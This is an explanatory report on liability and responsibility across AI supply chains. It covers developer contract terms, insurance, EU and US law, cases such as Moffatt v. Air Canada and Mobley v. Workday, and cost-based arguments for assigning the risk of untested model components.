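The intermediary's liability cap limits how much the buyer can recover, while the developer's cap only affects how the intermediary and the developer split that amount. A buyer that negotiates hard may get a small software firm to accept uncapped liability, but a firm with $500,000 in the bank cannot pay $1.94 million.

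The situation in the last row is realistic. IPsoft, which sells automation software, says in its terms for AI features that outputs are "not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate". IPsoft gives no indemnity for infringing output, and its customers must also follow the terms of the outside companies that supply the AI.

One model fault can also affect all of a firm's customers at once. If the firm had 20 customers like this chain, all with losses above the cap, it could owe them $3 million, which equals its annual revenue from them. It could recover at most $1.2 million from the developer.

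These contracts bind only the companies that agreed to them, and courts decide whether a supplier can rely on its terms against an injured outsider.

### Why suppliers disclaim accuracy

Suppliers have a reasonable case for limiting what they promise. A developer sells the same model to a shop that writes product descriptions and to a bank that reads payslips, and it cannot foresee how much harm an error would do to each. Similarly, Google says it has not tested its robotics models with every make of robot, so it does not guarantee how they will perform.

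The limits also affect the price. Anthropic's terms call them "an essential basis of the bargain". If one customer in a hundred suffered a $2 million loss each year and the developer had to cover these losses, the average cost would be $20,000 per customer. Spreading that cost evenly would raise a $60,000 price to $80,000. The shop with the product descriptions would then be paying for the bank's risk, unless the developer investigated each customer's use and charged accordingly.

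This is a good argument against unlimited liability for every customer's losses, but a weaker one for promising nothing about what the supplier controls. A developer can say which version of its model answered a request, or announce that it has compressed the weights, without knowing how a customer uses the model. It could also promise a stated accuracy on test questions agreed with the customer in advance, since the use would then be known.

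### Clauses that would narrow the gap

The software firm behind the furniture shop's chatbot could ask the developer for the following.

| Clause | Possible terms | What the firm could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The same weights, precision and filters for 12 months | Rely on a test for longer than a few weeks |
| Change notice | 30 days' notice, with the old and new versions both available | Ask both versions the same questions before switching |
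| Test access | Permission for the firm or its auditor to test accuracy and share the results with the shop | Get skilled help and give the shop evidence |
| Incident reporting | Notice within 72 hours of discovering a fault, with a list of affected requests | Find and correct the wrong replies |
| Duties passed down | The same duties for any host or subcontractor | Learn about faults outside the developer's own systems |

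Each clause has limits. A developer may need to change a pinned model immediately to block a dangerous misuse, so the contract would have to allow urgent changes with notice afterwards. An incident clause would not help anyone find a fault sooner, so Anthropic would still have taken a month to open an incident over the 2025 routing bug. But customers would then have learned which replies to recheck.

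Passing duties down matters most in a long chain. If the firm promises the shop 30 days' notice of model changes but the developer gives the firm none, the firm may break its promise without knowing it. The shop would then have a claim for breach, but it would not have received the warning it needed.

A customer needs bargaining power to get these terms. Anthropic's standard terms allow amendments signed by both sides, but a developer has little reason to negotiate with a firm that pays it $60,000 a year. A very large customer has more leverage, and so does a European bank that can point to a law requiring audit rights. A small integrator may do better to run an open model itself.

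Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, suggests that critics of standard terms may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate many separate contracts in a supply chain that keeps changing. It would also burden the developer if twenty customers each negotiated a different notice period. Standard clauses written by a regulator or a group of buyers would avoid much of this work and help firms too small to negotiate.

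### Public buyers

The US government often starts from the supplier's terms, even though it is large enough to insist on its own. For example, the reseller Carahsoft has filed a version of OpenAI's terms for federal purchases, with the usual clauses on who owns the output.

Some standard terms don't suit public buyers. Federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended payments, so an agency cannot accept, as written, a clause that makes the customer indemnify the supplier. Liability caps based on fees can also be too low to matter. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. A cap equal to 12 months' fees would be $1, unless the agency had negotiated a different one.

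OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for some of the clauses the software firm would want. It directs agencies to include ongoing testing and monitoring in their contracts, and to address notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. It sets no minimum accuracy for any use, so each agency has to decide what to test and what result is good enough. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully, but it doesn't specify an error rate either.

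In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, published a draft AI clause. The draft would have made the contractor responsible for compliance by the companies behind its product, such as a model developer, and would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. It was stricter than the old software security form, which exempted third-party components. It would also have been hard on small contractors, which would have owed the government duties that a large developer might refuse to accept.

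The FBI's agreements with its state partners set no accuracy requirements, so the FBI had no agreed standard to cite if a state's searches were inaccurate. A future agreement could name the software version, require notice of upgrades and provide for testing on 185 photos with known answers each year. The dispute over the FBI's authority would not arise, because the state would have agreed to the test.

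In the case of Mobile Fortify, ICE has no direct contract with NEC, so any promise NEC made about accuracy would be a promise to CBP. ICE would need its own agreement with CBP to receive test results or notice of changes. Agencies in the same department do not normally sue each other, so such an agreement would be useful for the information it provided rather than for compensation.

### Whether insurance fills the gap

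The furniture chain's general liability policy would probably not cover the $1.94 million that it cannot recover from the developer. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation, and the chain has lost only money.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from policies that might otherwise have covered it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for injury or property damage that arises from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for other policies, including *errors and omissions* cover, which pays for financial losses caused by mistakes in professional work. A software firm would normally rely on this cover if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Because insurers choose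 whether to add these exclusions, two firms with the same chatbot may have very different protection.

Munich Re has sold insurance for the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that covers losses from underperforming AI. An insurer can examine how a customer uses a model and price the cover accordingly. The developer of a general-purpose model does not do this for each API customer.

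Such a policy needs evidence of how well the model performed before the loss. If the chain's insurer agreed to pay when accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the chain would need about 140 graded answers from before the drop and about 140 from after it, and would have to collect the first set before anything went wrong. An integrator that had never tested its chatbot might be unable to prove that accuracy had fallen.

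## What statutes and courts decide

A contract binds only the parties to it, so a liability cap in a model developer's terms cannot limit what the developer owes to someone outside the contract who is injured by its model. That person's claim depends on statutes and on *tort* law, the rules under which courts award compensation for harm outside a contract. Regulators can also act against a company, sometimes before any harm occurs.

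### When an integrator becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The duties are heaviest for *high-risk* systems, which include software for selecting job applicants or judging whether people are creditworthy. Their providers must manage each system's risks, ensure it is accurate enough, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An integrator that builds a recruitment tool on a rented model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that tool, even though it did not train the model.

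Article 25 extends these duties to companies that may have built nothing. A distributor, a user or any other third party becomes the provider if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

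Suppose the manager of the furniture shop pastes forty job applications into the support chatbot and asks it to rank them. The software firm sold the chatbot to answer questions about returns, but recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The shop has probably replaced the software firm as the provider of that system, which is now high-risk, and so must produce technical documentation for a model it has never examined.

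Cobbe and colleagues had criticised a draft of the Act for this result. The final text partly addresses the criticism by requiring the original provider to give the new provider the information, technical access and other help it can reasonably expect. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the software firm's terms could therefore leave the shop to meet all of the duties without that help.

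The exemption is fair to the software firm, which should not have to write recruitment documentation because a customer misused a returns chatbot. The shop can also avoid the problem by having a person read the forty applications. The rule is harder on an integrator that doesn't realise it applies to them. In Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, a lawyer commenting on the European Commission's draft guidelines for high-risk systems warned that how a system is classified can affect companies further along the chain that modify or rebrand it.

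Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A firm that builds a recruitment tool can use this requirement to ask a large developer for more than the developer's standard terms offer. However, the Act does not expressly require the agreement to include an error rate, and its list of fines, as adopted in 2024, does not mention suppliers that refuse to sign one.

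### What model developers must tell integrators

Article 53 gives integrators some information without any negotiation. The developer of a general-purpose model must provide documents to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These must give the companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and allow them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, including:

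- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- its acceptable use policy and licence;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation.

A European bank that built a payslip reader on a rented model would therefore be entitled to some information about the training data, which the developer in the earlier example refused to give. But the annex does not require accuracy figures on any task. The duty to explain the model's limitations might cover a known weakness, such as trouble with rules that have exceptions, although a developer could argue that a general warning about errors is enough.

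The documents also go only to the company that integrates the model. The software firm would receive them, but the furniture shop would have to ask the firm. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide these documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an EU regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed key AI Act obligations for high-risk systems.

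| Duties | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 documents for integrators | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

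The high-risk duties therefore don't apply to the shop that ranks job applicants until December 2027. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them alongside separate guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. Neither set appears to have been published by early December 2026.

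Breaching the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act does not compensate anyone. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, then withdrew it in 2025. The main new source of compensation for people in the EU injured by a faulty AI component is product liability law.

### A patient's claim under the Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date forward by one day.

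Suppose that in 2027 a German hospital buys an infusion pump that reads typed drug orders, and the pump maker rents the language model from an American developer. The model turns an order for 1.0 mg into one for 10 mg, and neither the pump's range check nor a nurse catches the error. The patient survives with kidney damage that costs her €300,000 in lost earnings and medical care.

The pump is a product. Under the Directive, so is software, whether the customer installs a copy or uses it through the cloud. A *component* can be something intangible or a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. The rented model seems to qualify as a component on either basis.

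The patient can therefore claim against both companies. The pump maker is liable for a defect in its pump, including one caused by a component it chose to build in. The developer is liable if its model was defective and made the pump defective. Because the developer is outside the EU, she can also claim against any company that imported the model or acts as the developer's authorised representative.

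The claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless, but she must prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so a line in the manual such as "AI can make mistakes" would do little to protect the pump maker from liability.

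### Evidence and presumptions

The patient knows what dose she received but not why she received it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require a company to present technical records in a form she can understand.

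A defendant has to disclose only what is "at the defendant's disposal", and the pump maker has no records of how the developer trained or updated the model. The Directive leaves it to national law whether someone who is not a party to the case must disclose evidence. The patient therefore has a good reason to sue the developer as well, even if the pump maker could afford to pay the whole claim.

The Directive also allows a court to presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

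| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
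| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she could not prove |

If the pump's log records the order as 1.0 mg and the dose as 10 mg, she may be able to rely on the presumption in the third row. If there is no such log, she may need the one in the last row. The Directive lists machine learning as an example of complexity that can make proof too difficult, and she would not have to explain how the model works to show this difficulty. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with records that show the doctor typed 10.

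### Whether the pump maker can say it could not test the model

Liability does not depend on fault, so the pump maker would not normally have a defence if it showed that it ran 3,000 test orders without an error, or that the developer gave it no means of finding this defect. The Directive excuses a company if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what this company knew. If the developer could have found the problem by running typed drug orders through its model, the defect was discoverable, and the pump maker's lack of access would not matter.

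The pump maker is also not excused if the developer introduced the fault in an update after the hospital bought the pump. A manufacturer can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software or a connected service within its control. Under the Directive, a component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer agreed to its integration or supply. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what either company owes the patient, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce liability under the Directive.

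The developer, as a component maker, has a defence if the defect in the finished product is due to the product's design or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the developer. Suppose the pump maker's software removed full stops, including decimal points, to shorten each order before sending it. The model would have received "10 mg" and read it correctly, so the patient would have a claim only against the pump maker.

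The case is harder when a developer's terms forbid medical use. The Directive bars the developer from using those terms to limit its liability to the patient. The developer could still argue that its model was safe for general use and that the defect was the decision to let it read drug orders. The patient would reply that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that a developer can foresee medical uses of a general-purpose model. The Directive does not settle this, so courts will have to decide.

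### Who finally pays

If both companies are liable, the patient can collect the full €300,000 from either. If she collects it from the pump maker and a court considers the developer two-thirds to blame, the pump maker can seek €200,000 from the developer, subject to national law.

The contract between the two companies then affects how they divide the loss. If it caps the developer's liability at the €60,000 in fees that the pump maker paid over the previous year, the developer will offer €60,000, leaving the pump maker to bear €240,000. If the patient had sued the developer instead, the developer might have relied on a clause requiring customers to cover claims about their own applications, and the pump maker could have borne the entire loss.

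The Directive expressly lets a small software company agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not claim money back from it. National courts will have to decide whether a large developer can get the same protection through its standard terms, because the Directive does not address this. A developer could argue that commercial parties are free to divide the loss as they wish, while a pump maker could argue that the exception for small companies would be unnecessary if everyone had that freedom.

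An integrator that uses an open-source model may have nobody to claim from. The Directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects. If the pump maker runs an open model, it controls the updates but may be the only company that can be sued.

### Harms the Directive leaves out

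The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A shopper who relied on the wrong returns period would have no claim under it, nor would a loan applicant whose income the bank's model misread. They would need to claim under contract, consumer, data protection or discrimination law.

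The Directive also excludes information as such. If a shop's chatbot told a customer that a tall bookcase did not need fixing to the wall, and the bookcase fell on her, the shop might argue that the chatbot only supplied information, like a book containing a mistake. The customer would argue that the software malfunctioned. Her argument seems stronger, because the Directive treats AI systems as products and says that software can cause damage through its execution. However, the Directive does not mention chatbots that give bad advice.

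The injured person's country must also pass a law to put the Directive into effect. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, counted only three countries that had done so by September: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A person injured in a country with no new law generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, though courts there should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

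National versions also differ. Lanphear and colleagues note that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which arguably makes the presumption easier to obtain. Finland will continue to deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. A Finnish patient would therefore have a stronger claim over the same pump than a German patient.

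### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest among these laws to imposing a direct duty to check third-party components. A manufacturer of a product with digital elements must exercise due diligence when integrating such components, including free, open-source ones, so that they do not compromise the product's cybersecurity. The Act suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether a public database lists any known flaws in it, and running further security tests where the risk warrants them.

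If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maker or maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. It must keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission has announced practical guidance for businesses of all sizes (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

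For a maker of smart heaters that used LiteLLM, due diligence would probably include locking LiteLLM to a specific version and watching for security warnings. It would not include checking whether the AI model behind the heater interpreted requests correctly, unless an attacker could exploit the errors. The Act largely excludes medical devices and cars because they have their own cybersecurity rules.

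Breaking the Act could also help an injured person win compensation. If an attacker used an unpatched flaw to overheat a customer's home and caused a fire, the customer could cite the breach of a mandatory safety requirement and ask the court to presume that the heater was defective.

### The component parts doctrine in the United States

American product liability law varies by state, but many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Section 5 covers component suppliers. A supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

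1. The component was defective in itself, and the defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

In other cases, only the maker of the finished product is responsible for choosing an unsuitable component. The usual justification is that a company that sells valves or chains to many manufacturers cannot be an expert in every machine that uses them. Model developers are in a similar position, and could argue that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because it sometimes misreads drug orders.

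The second rule discourages the cooperation that the car industry's rules depend on and that Article 25 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A developer that sends engineers to help the pump maker choose a model, write its instructions and test the result may become liable for the pump, and would be safer answering no questions. But a developer that takes part in the design is better placed to notice a danger, so it is reasonable to expect more from it.

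A Florida mother has already used this theory against a supplier of AI technology. After her son's suicide, she sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let her proceed with the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because she had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never considered whether Google had substantially participated. The case also left open how far American courts will treat software, or a model behind an API, as a product.

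### Careless selection and testing

An injured person can also sue for negligence, which requires proof that a company failed to take reasonable care. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), a wooden car wheel collapsed and the driver was hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not tested it, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. New York's highest court held that Buick had to put bought-in parts through "ordinary and simple tests", even though its supplier was reputable. A manufacturer has no general right to rely on its supplier without checking the parts it supplies.

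The care required depends on the danger. The judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the pump maker could spend $20,000 to test the model on realistic drug orders and correct the errors it found, which would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million injury from 2% to 0.5%. The expected benefit is 1.5% of $5 million, or $75,000 a year, so the maker should do it. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but they weigh the same considerations.

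If the developer's terms forbid the test, the pump maker can argue that this precaution was unavailable, but it would then have to explain why it did not take another. If an independent check on every dose would reduce the risk as much as the test would, for $30,000, leaving it out would also be negligent. The maker could also have used simpler software to read drug orders. Being unable to test a component is a weak defense against a claim that a company should not have used it in that way, though it is a good defense against a claim that the company tested badly.

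A company is generally not negligent for failing to guard against a risk it could not have foreseen, and lawyers disagree about how far an AI's errors are foreseeable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. By contrast, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm needs to be foreseeable, so an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

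The second view is more convincing for the pump. It is enough that misread orders were probable, as in Thompson's test for excusable ignorance. Selbst's point is stronger when a model causes a kind of harm that nobody had associated with its use.

Negligence law is less useful to people who have lost only money, because American courts often refuse to compensate such losses under it. They make some exceptions, including for certain careless statements that a person relied on.

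### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to everyone in the supply chain, so the shop, the software firm and the developer could not make that claim about the chatbot.

AB 316 does not make companies automatically liable, however. A defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that another company was at fault. The software firm could argue, for example, that the developer changed the model without telling it, though it could not simply blame the model. Because the dispute is then about what each company did, records of tests, versions and update notices become useful.

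### *Mobley v. Workday*

In most of these examples, the supplier tries to leave responsibility with its customer, but a supplier can still be sued directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers that used its hiring software. He says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs with those employers, and that the software's screening discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

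Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. The court allowed the case to continue because Workday might be the employers' agent, which the federal discrimination laws can treat as an employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the decision relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had. It was plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. A spreadsheet that sorted applicants in the order an employer chose would be much less likely to make its supplier an agent.

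Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that in May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, so that other applicants could join. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice only because it has worse effects on older people. HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view, but the California court did not.

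Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the effect of the court's order of 6 March 2026 as "not much, carry on", though some commentators overstated its importance. A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations were true, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. On 22 June the court also refused to dismiss claims under California law, and on 6 July it refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

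The agency theory does not excuse employers. If a selection method disproportionately screens out one group, the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work may require the employer to show that the method is related to the job. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, the reputation of a test's publisher was no substitute for evidence that the test was valid. An employer that had never validated a screening tool it bought would therefore lack the evidence it needed most. The federal government has since become less willing to bring such cases, but private plaintiffs such as Mobley still can.

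### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A Canadian case from 2024 closely resembles the sofa example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

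The tribunal treated the claim as one for *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed him a duty of care;
2. its statement was untrue or misleading;
3. it had made the statement carelessly;
4. he had reasonably relied on it;
5. he had lost money as a result.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

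The tribunal said little about what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada did not describe the chatbot or any tests, so the tribunal did not need to decide how much testing would have been enough. An airline that had asked its chatbot 200 questions about fares and corrected the errors would have had a better case, though it might still have lost.

The tribunal did not address who had supplied the chatbot or whether Air Canada could recover the money from that company, which is understandable in a dispute over a few hundred dollars between a passenger and an airline. Moffatt needed to identify only the company whose website he had used, however many suppliers were involved. The decision does not bind other courts, but a furniture shop that told a customer "the model belongs to somebody else" would probably not escape liability that way.

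### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is liable | What a claimant or regulator must prove | Is inability to test a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, including an integrator that becomes one under Article 25 | A breach of the provider's duties; no harm is necessary | No, though suppliers may have to help the provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The developer of a general-purpose model | Missing or inadequate documents | Not relevant, because the developer has the model |
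| EU Product Liability Directive | The product's maker and the component's maker, each for the whole loss | Damage, a defect and a causal link, with help from presumptions | No, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | A breach of its security duties, such as due diligence over components | Not by itself; the manufacturer can use other checks or another component |
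| US component parts doctrine | The product's maker; the supplier only if its component was defective or it substantially participated in the integration | A defect that caused the harm | Usually not for the product's maker |
| US negligence law | Any company that failed to take reasonable care | Careless selection, testing or use that caused foreseeable harm | Sometimes, if using the untested component was itself reasonable |
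| California's AB 316 | Nobody new; it removes a defence | Whatever the underlying claim requires | It bars only the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| US employment discrimination law | The employer, and possibly a vendor that acts as its agent | Discrimination, or in some cases a disproportionate effect that the employer can't justify | No; without validation, the employer has less to justify the tool with |
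| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | The company that made the statement through its chatbot | A careless, untrue statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | Air Canada did not raise it |

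## Which party should carry responsibility

Legislators and courts built the existing rules one problem at a time, so the rules don't express a single view of who ought to answer for an untested component. There are four main positions:

1. The integrator answers for everything it deploys.
2. The supplier answers for defects that only it could find.
3. Both are fully liable to the victim and settle the bill between themselves.
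4. A public or shared tester supplies the evidence that neither company will.

Two hypothetical pharmacies each rent a language model to translate medicine labels from English into Spanish. In each case, the model leaves the word "once" in English on a patient's label. In Spanish, *once* means eleven, so the patient takes eleven tablets a day instead of one, and her injuries cost $300,000.

The careful pharmacy had a Spanish-speaking pharmacist check 3,000 labels before launch, and she found no errors. The developer later changed a filter without telling anyone, and the model began to make this mistake on one label in 20,000. If the pharmacy had repeated its whole test the next day, it would have had about a 14% chance of seeing the error. A spelling checker would have missed it because *once* is also a Spanish word.

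The careless pharmacy never tested anything. Its model made the mistake on one label in 25, so an employee who read 100 labels would have had a 98% chance of finding it.

| Position | Careful pharmacy, hidden change | Careless pharmacy, no test |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator answers for everything | Pharmacy pays | Pharmacy pays |
| Supplier answers for what only it could find | Developer pays | Pharmacy pays |
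| Both fully liable | Patient collects from either, and the developer should bear the cost in the end | Patient collects from either, and the pharmacy should bear most of the cost in the end |
| Shared tester | Does not decide who pays, but might have found the error | Does not decide who pays, but would have left the pharmacy with no excuse |

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed a way to choose between such rules. He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and the precautions against them. A ban on translation software would prevent every error of this kind, but many patients would then get labels they could not read. One way to minimize the combined cost is to put the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the least expense.

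Suppose the hidden filter change creates a 10% chance each year of a $300,000 injury, an expected loss of $30,000. The developer could prevent the injury by running a set of standard label phrases through the model before each change, for $5,000 a year. The pharmacy could prevent it only by having a bilingual pharmacist read every label, for $80,000. If the developer has to pay for injuries, it will spend the $5,000, but if the pharmacy has to pay, it will accept the $30,000 risk instead of spending $80,000, and patients will continue to get hurt.

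The pharmacy may be the cheapest cost avoider for the error on one label in 25, because an employee could have found the problem in a few hours. Which party should carry responsibility therefore depends on the fault, and a rule that always assigns it to the same party will sometimes be wrong.

If the two companies could bargain easily, where the law put the loss would matter less, because the pharmacy could pay the developer $5,000 to run the phrases. But standard API terms leave little room for such deals. Calabresi suggested that when nobody can tell who the cheapest cost avoider is, the loss should fall on the party best placed to make deals with the others. That favours putting the loss on the developer, because it writes the contract for all its customers and a small customer can usually only accept it.

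### One shared test or a thousand separate ones

Suppose 1,000 companies build products on the same model. If each pays $50,000 to test it thoroughly, they spend $50 million. Alternatively, somebody could test the model once, upstream, for $2 million, and each company could add a $10,000 check on its own cases. That would cost $12 million in total. For n companies, the two arrangements cost the same when:

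50,000n = 2,000,000 + 10,000n

This gives n = 50. With fewer than 50 companies, separate tests are cheaper. With more, they waste money.

Calabresi's total also includes the cost of accidents that still happen. Assume general faults in the model would cause $100 million in losses, and either a full test or the upstream test would find them all. Assume also that 50 of the companies have a local problem, such as unusual label wording, that would cost $400,000 each. The upstream test cannot find these problems, but a company's own test finds them 80% of the time.

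| Arrangement | Cost of testing | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | $0 | $120 million | $120 million |
| Every company runs a full test | $50 million | $4 million | $54 million |
| Upstream test only | $2 million | $20 million | $22 million |
| Upstream test and local checks | $12 million | $4 million | $16 million |

Dropping the local checks would save $10 million but add $16 million in losses. The upstream tester could not make up for the missing checks by testing more, because it doesn't have each company's labels. On these figures, a $10,000 check is worthwhile for a company that could lose more than $250,000 from a local problem. A furniture shop with less at stake could reasonably run a smaller check, such as asking its chatbot 200 questions, which takes about a day.

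Separate tests are wasteful mainly when they check for the same things. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 1% chance of finding a rare fault, at least one would almost certainly find it, whereas a single upstream test that missed it would mislead them all. But the others would benefit only if a company that found the fault told them.

Somebody also has to pay for the upstream test. No customer would spend $2 million on a test that mostly benefits other customers. The developer could recover the cost by charging each customer $2,000, but it would then be testing its own product.

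### Holding the integrator responsible for everything

The argument for holding the integrator responsible is that it chose the use, profits from it, knows what is at stake and can stop. GAO made perhaps the best case for this when it told the FBI to assess the results it used, regardless of who owned the systems.

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid shows what can go wrong when an integrator doesn't validate a component. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid's face recognition software wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a bad match. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and that a vendor's contract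 disclaimed accuracy. If such a disclaimer excused the integrator, customers would have had nobody to hold responsible.

Full responsibility also makes an integrator consider alternatives to the component. No reasonable test would have saved the careful pharmacy's patient, but a fixed list of approved translations for common instructions would have. A pharmacy liable only for careless testing has less reason to consider such a list.

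*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains why one organisation may stay responsible even when AI agents move the work to others. It distinguishes the *interface boundary*, where users start tasks and software routes the work, from the *accountability boundary*, where people keep evidence, review results and sign them off. An agent can move the interface to another company without moving the accountability. This is most likely when an output is expensive to check or responsibility for it is hard to transfer. For example, an accounting firm might use an outside tool to extract figures from documents but keep control of the audit sign-off.

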